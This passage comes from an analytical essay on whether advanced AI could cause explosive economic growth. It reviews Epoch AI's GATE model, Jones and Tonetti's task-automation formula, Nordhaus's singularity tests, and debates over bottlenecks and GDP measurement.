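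The introduction drops the condition that AGI arrives and still puts the odds of "widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth" this century at about even. That is a stronger claim, because it has to allow for the chance that AGI never arrives. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, roughly Ajeya Cotra's estimate for human-level AI, even odds of explosive growth after that give 40% overall. This is still within the range for "about as likely as not", so the two estimates are compatible but different. The discussion also calls explosive growth plausible without the condition, but leaves the case for AGI to other work.

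The abstract gives no odds, saying only that explosive growth "seems plausible" with AI that can broadly substitute for human labour, and that high confidence is unwarranted. Epoch AI's own summary, *Explosive Growth from AI*, states the odds without the condition that such AI is developed, and later raises them to "perhaps slightly better than even". Google DeepMind's safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), likewise credits the review with even odds of explosive growth by the end of the century, mentioning the uncertainty but not the condition. This reports the introduction fairly, but readers would think the estimate already allows for the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive.

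### From a review to a simulation

The review mostly takes capable AI as given. In March 2025 the same institute released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which also simulates how such AI gets built. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop in which investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. The resulting computing power is used to train systems that can do more tasks and to run them as "digital workers". These workers raise output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, considered this combination of AI development, automation and investment its main contribution.

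Epoch AI's launch announcement for its model, *GATE* (2025), puts growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that with the model's default settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it reaches 30% once automation covers between 50% and 70%.

They also ran the model with three more cautious assumptions: that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, that investors doubt whether full automation is possible, and that people who lose their tasks to AI never move to other ones. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when 40% of tasks were automated, and became explosive around full automation.

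The default settings also produce growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. In the model, ideal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and far more than the world was spending. Potlogea and Ho take this gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that investors may know something the model doesn't include. That seems at least as likely, given how much the model leaves out.

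GATE's growth figures are too low because the model has no technological progress outside AI. It therefore excludes the feedback behind the review's first and strongest argument. According to *GATE*, including this feedback would often produce hyperbolic growth and unlimited future consumption, which the model's method of choosing the best investment plan can't easily handle. GATE's fast growth therefore comes from multiplying workers and automating tasks, as in the review's second and third arguments.

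Most of the other omissions are bottlenecks. The model leaves out shortages of training data and laws that reserve jobs for people. It doesn't separate physical work from office work, and it assumes that software alone can eventually do every task, without the cost of robots. It uses a single fixed number, ρ, to describe how human and AI work depend on each other throughout the transition. Users can add a fixed resource such as land and make rapid chip-building more expensive, but the paper lists electricity supply and chip-making capacity among the limits the model doesn't fully capture.

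Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions, but others have used them that way. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) uses a 2025 Epoch estimate, alongside forecasts by banks and economists, as a source for a chart of US output up to 2035. These forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%.

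## Why do many economists expect bottlenecks to hold growth down?

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely, partly because economists disagree about what work AI can't do and how much that work would hold back the rest of the economy. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report, uses corn to illustrate the problem. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of it in 12 hours with a single combine. But machines like that have made corn so cheap that further improvements hardly affect GDP. Farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. A growing share of spending goes to things that improve slowly, such as repairing windows and treating broken legs, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease.

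### How weak links limit output

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI. They treated production as a set of tasks that complement one another, so more of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. The economist Matt Clancy makes the argument without equations in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 magazine debate with Tamay Besiroglu.

Suppose that inventing enough to keep growth at 2% a year requires many tasks, all of them essential. If machines do half the tasks instantly and the people who did them stop working, invention goes no faster, because the other half takes as long as before. If those people retrain and help with the other half, invention takes half the time. Now suppose that each year machines take over 1% of the tasks, while every task needs 1% more hours because ideas get harder to find. The two effects cancel, and growth stays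 at 2%, much as it did in the twentieth century. In this model, growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or reaches 100%.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for the gain from partial automation. (This is Charles Jones, who works with Christopher Tonetti at Stanford.) If tasks that account for a share s of spending become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

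(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If s is 90% and σ is 0.5, output rises tenfold. That is a huge gain, but it is finite and happens only once. Spread over nine years it adds about 29% a year to growth. Over 20 years it adds 12%, and over 40 years about 6%.

The result depends heavily on σ, as the formula shows:

| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
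|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 10 times | 100 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu also used a σ of 0.5, but their hundredfold rise is ten times larger than the figure here because they assumed that all displaced workers would move to the remaining tasks. The size of the rise therefore depends heavily on how well workers can make that move, for example whether a former accountant can become a good electrician.

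Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.3. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country less than 2% richer. Automating all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would add 18%. Charles Jones has also published a calculation in which cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the gain from that calculation as 19%, which is what the formula gives when σ is 0.2.

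### Past automation as a guide

Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure how much of past American growth came from automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several sectors and estimate how automated each task was at various dates. They call this measurement "heroic". They estimate that the automated share of tasks in private business as a whole rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

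They then worked out how fast machines and people must have improved to produce the growth that occurred. In private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as fast at the tasks they already did. On this account, most of the benefit of automation comes from giving machines new tasks.

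The estimate depends a lot on ChatGPT's answers. If machines took over tasks at half the pace those answers indicate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. This is a serious weakness because it is hard to check ChatGPT's answers about what an American factory did by hand in 1957.

Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. In one simulation, machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at today's growth rate. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In newer slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*,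 Charles Jones (2026) raises the growth figure for 2040 to 13%.

The slower simulation is less conservative than it looks. Its long-run growth depends on Φ, which measures the total strength of the feedback between output, research and automation. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ is 2.06 in the computer-industry version and 0.95 in the slower one. At 0.95, growth settles at 19% a year, though only after a very long time. By the same formula, a Φ of 0.97 would give 32%, which is above the usual threshold for explosive growth. Historical data of this quality isn't precise enough to distinguish 0.95 from 0.97, or either from 1.

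Jones and Tonetti disagree with Davidson mainly about timing. Jones wrote in his slides, "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or lose them all.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all the parts of this model. New ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, so nobody can concentrate research on the bottleneck tasks, where the profits would be. The model also has no separate category for ideas about AI, so AI can't speed up its own development in particular. Both omissions probably make growth in the model too slow. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building a model with them.

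In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He or she accepts most of the framework but thinks general-purpose robots will match human workers by about 2030. Charles Jones and Tonetti list rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night among the jobs that people will keep for decades. If robots could do such jobs by 2030, the low σ would matter much less, because the scarce inputs would no longer be human. Bayesian Investor argues that robotics now faces mostly ordinary engineering problems, but this is a personal forecast.

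### Looking for early signs

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tried to identify the statistical signs that growth was about to take off. If computers and software can easily replace other inputs (σ is above 1), firms should use more and more of them as they improve, and the owners of this technology should receive a growing share of income. Growth should then speed up.

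The table is based on a summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online forum discussion. Versions of Nordhaus's paper differ slightly in which tests they list.

| Measure | Expected before a singularity | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100% | Rising by about half a point a year |
| Price of capital goods | Falls fast | Falling slowly, except for computers |
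| Capital stock relative to output | Rises | Falling slowly |
| Information technology's share of capital | Becomes dominant | Rising, but over a century away |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing |

Only capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital moved toward the levels Nordhaus was looking for, and at their current pace both would take about a century to get there. Direct estimates of how easily capital replaces labour were too close to 1 to settle the matter.

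Capital's share of income in American private business has continued to rise, from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023 by Jones and Tonetti's estimate, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, growth passes 20% a year when the share reaches about 80%. At the recent pace, that would happen around 2120, which is no earlier than the date Nordhaus found.

These tests are good at detecting a gradual approach to a singularity but much worse at ruling out a sudden one, since a technology that can't yet replace most workers may have little effect on income shares until it can. A participant in the forum discussion took Nordhaus's results as real evidence against an early singularity but still gave it a meaningful probability. They also noted that periods of slow growth tend to persist, which Roodman's model doesn't account for, and thought this should delay Roodman's date by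 at least 20 to 40 years.

### Arguments with Davidson and Epoch

Davidson had argued that because growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3% a year, another tenfold rise to 30% was at least possible. Benjamin Jones replied that the ratio depends on the ancient growth rate, which nobody knows well. The rise would be a hundredfold if growth started at 0.03%, and infinite if it started at zero. In his view, history shows that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that the ratio was fragile and said he would rely on it less. But he pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to wrongly dismiss growth of 3%.

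Jones also doubted that an economy could rebuild itself so quickly. At 30% a year, income per person grows about 700-fold in 25 years, which would mean replacing most existing equipment many times over while the owners of the old equipment lobbied against it. Davidson suggested an easier route, which was to raise everyone from the average world income of about $10,000 a year to the $1 million a year that some people already consume. Doing so within 18 years would mean growth of about 30% a year without inventing new kinds of luxury. Jones answered that poor countries are mostly poor because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and that nobody had explained how AI would fix those. Jones has the better argument here, although Davidson is probably right that cheap expertise would help.

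Jones and Davidson also disagreed about how much income would rise if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Jones said it would rise by only 50%, while Davidson said it would quadruple. The formula gives Davidson's answer when σ is 2/3 and Jones's when σ is about 0.37. Each described his parameter as the usual one. Even a quadrupling would allow only about five years of 30% annual growth, after which AI would have to take over more tasks or invent something new that people wanted. The two were closer by the end of the exchange. Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it, and Davidson agreed that longer periods were less likely.

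In the magazine debate, Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to hold growth down. Crops need time to grow, and drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress. An AI system may have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because nobody has recorded the data. People may want human judges and live musicians. Licensing laws protect many professions, and some of the extra intelligence would go into contests such as advertising and patent disputes, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Clancy expected these obstacles together to prevent explosive growth, though he did not think any one of them would do so alone. He put the chance of explosive growth at 10% to 20%, even with AI that could do most or all human tasks. Explosive growth here meant at least ten times the past century's growth rate for a decade or more.

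Besiroglu put the probability at 65%. He argued that researchers could run many experiments at once and replace others with simulations, and that the profits from automation would put pressure on governments to relax their rules. Clancy reasonably considered much of this speculative, but the obstacles he listed are also guesses that nobody has yet tested against very capable AI.

Besiroglu's other reply was that AI needn't do everything. He thought that if it took over 75% of tasks, having ten times as many digital workers would have about the same effect as doubling all human labour. This is roughly right if σ is 1/3 or higher. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, even unlimited digital workers would raise output only 1.8-fold if none of the displaced people moved into the remaining jobs. If all of them did, output would rise about sevenfold.

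Clancy observed that dockers and human calculators had moved to other work too, and growth had stayed at 2%. Besiroglu argued that earlier machines each took over a small part of production and required expensive reorganisation, whereas AI could take over many tasks at once. Both accepted that explosive growth needs either full automation or automation much faster than any in the past.

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond argued that Davidson's and Epoch's conclusions follow almost trivially from their equations, in which a small difference in returns to scale separates ordinary growth from explosive growth. Hammond expected the returns to extra research to fall towards zero. He also pointed to Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of guest workers has made each one's labour worth very little.

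Erdil and Besiroglu's review already contains part of an answer. Its condition for accelerating growth holds over a wide range of values, and its second argument holds even without new ideas. The Qatar example is also misleading, because in these models machines and buildings increase along with the workers. Hammond has a stronger case for doubting that estimates from the modern economy would hold in one a thousand times larger, since nobody has evidence about that.

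Hammond also argued that production has to end in consumption, and that people have only so many hours to consume. He compared robots that built only more robots to China's empty cities. Davidson had partly anticipated this in his exchange with Jones by separating what humans consume from a broader total that includes what AIs and robots use. He thought the broader total could grow at 30% a year for longer than human consumption could. That growth would still count as output, though much of it might do people little good. Hammond himself expected AI to speed up growth dramatically but temporarily.

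### When automation is fast

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) answer the weak-link argument most directly in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. Their model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Better chips, for example, help people who write software. In a second feedback loop, higher economic output pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

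In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Most of the earlier arguments required far more automation outside AI. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't overturn the result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast", but Clancy, Jones and Tonetti doubt that it will. The simulation shows that a low σ isn't enough to rule out an explosion, but it doesn't establish how fast firms will automate the remaining tasks.

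A further constraint is how fast factories can produce more factories. The research organisation Forethought estimated this from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It found that an economy could double about once a year if labour were free, which would require cheap robots that can do physical work. That is well above the 30% threshold, so building machines wouldn't be the obstacle if the estimate is even roughly right.

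### What GDP would record

The economist Philip Trammell argues that real GDP might not reflect even a complete transformation of the economy, because it is an index, not a quantity. Statisticians can't add up haircuts and computers directly, so they weight the growth of each product by its share of spending. If software is 2% of spending, and its quantity doubles while its price halves, measured GDP rises by about 1.5%. If its price falls faster than its quantity rises, its share of spending shrinks and the next doubling adds less to GDP. Charles Jones notes that today's computers are roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best ones of the early 1970s, yet the trend of American growth has not visibly changed.

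This complicates the debate, because both sides use 30% growth as the dividing line. People could cure most diseases without the economy growing that fast. Low growth would therefore be weak evidence that AI had changed little, though it would still show that measured output hadn't exploded.

### Forecasts and the data for 2026

Economists' near-term forecasts are mostly low. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, or under 1% in total. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Neither estimate covers AI that does nearly every job.

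In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, economists gave a 14% chance to the fastest scenario for AI progress. They disagreed more about AI's economic effects than about how quickly it would advance. Different assumptions about σ may be one reason. Under the formula for free tasks, two economists who both expect AI to take over tasks that make up 90% of spending could predict anything from a 1.8-fold to a hundredfold rise in output.

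AI advanced very fast in 2026, but Charles Jones's slides from May of that year still showed average American income growing along its old trend of 2% a year. This is very weak evidence about what happens when AI replaces nearly all labour, because AI hasn't done so yet and both sides expect modest growth while people still do most of the essential work. But the steady trend is evidence against models in which growth should already have taken off, such as Jones's computer-industry simulation, which starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7% a year, more than twice the long-run American average.
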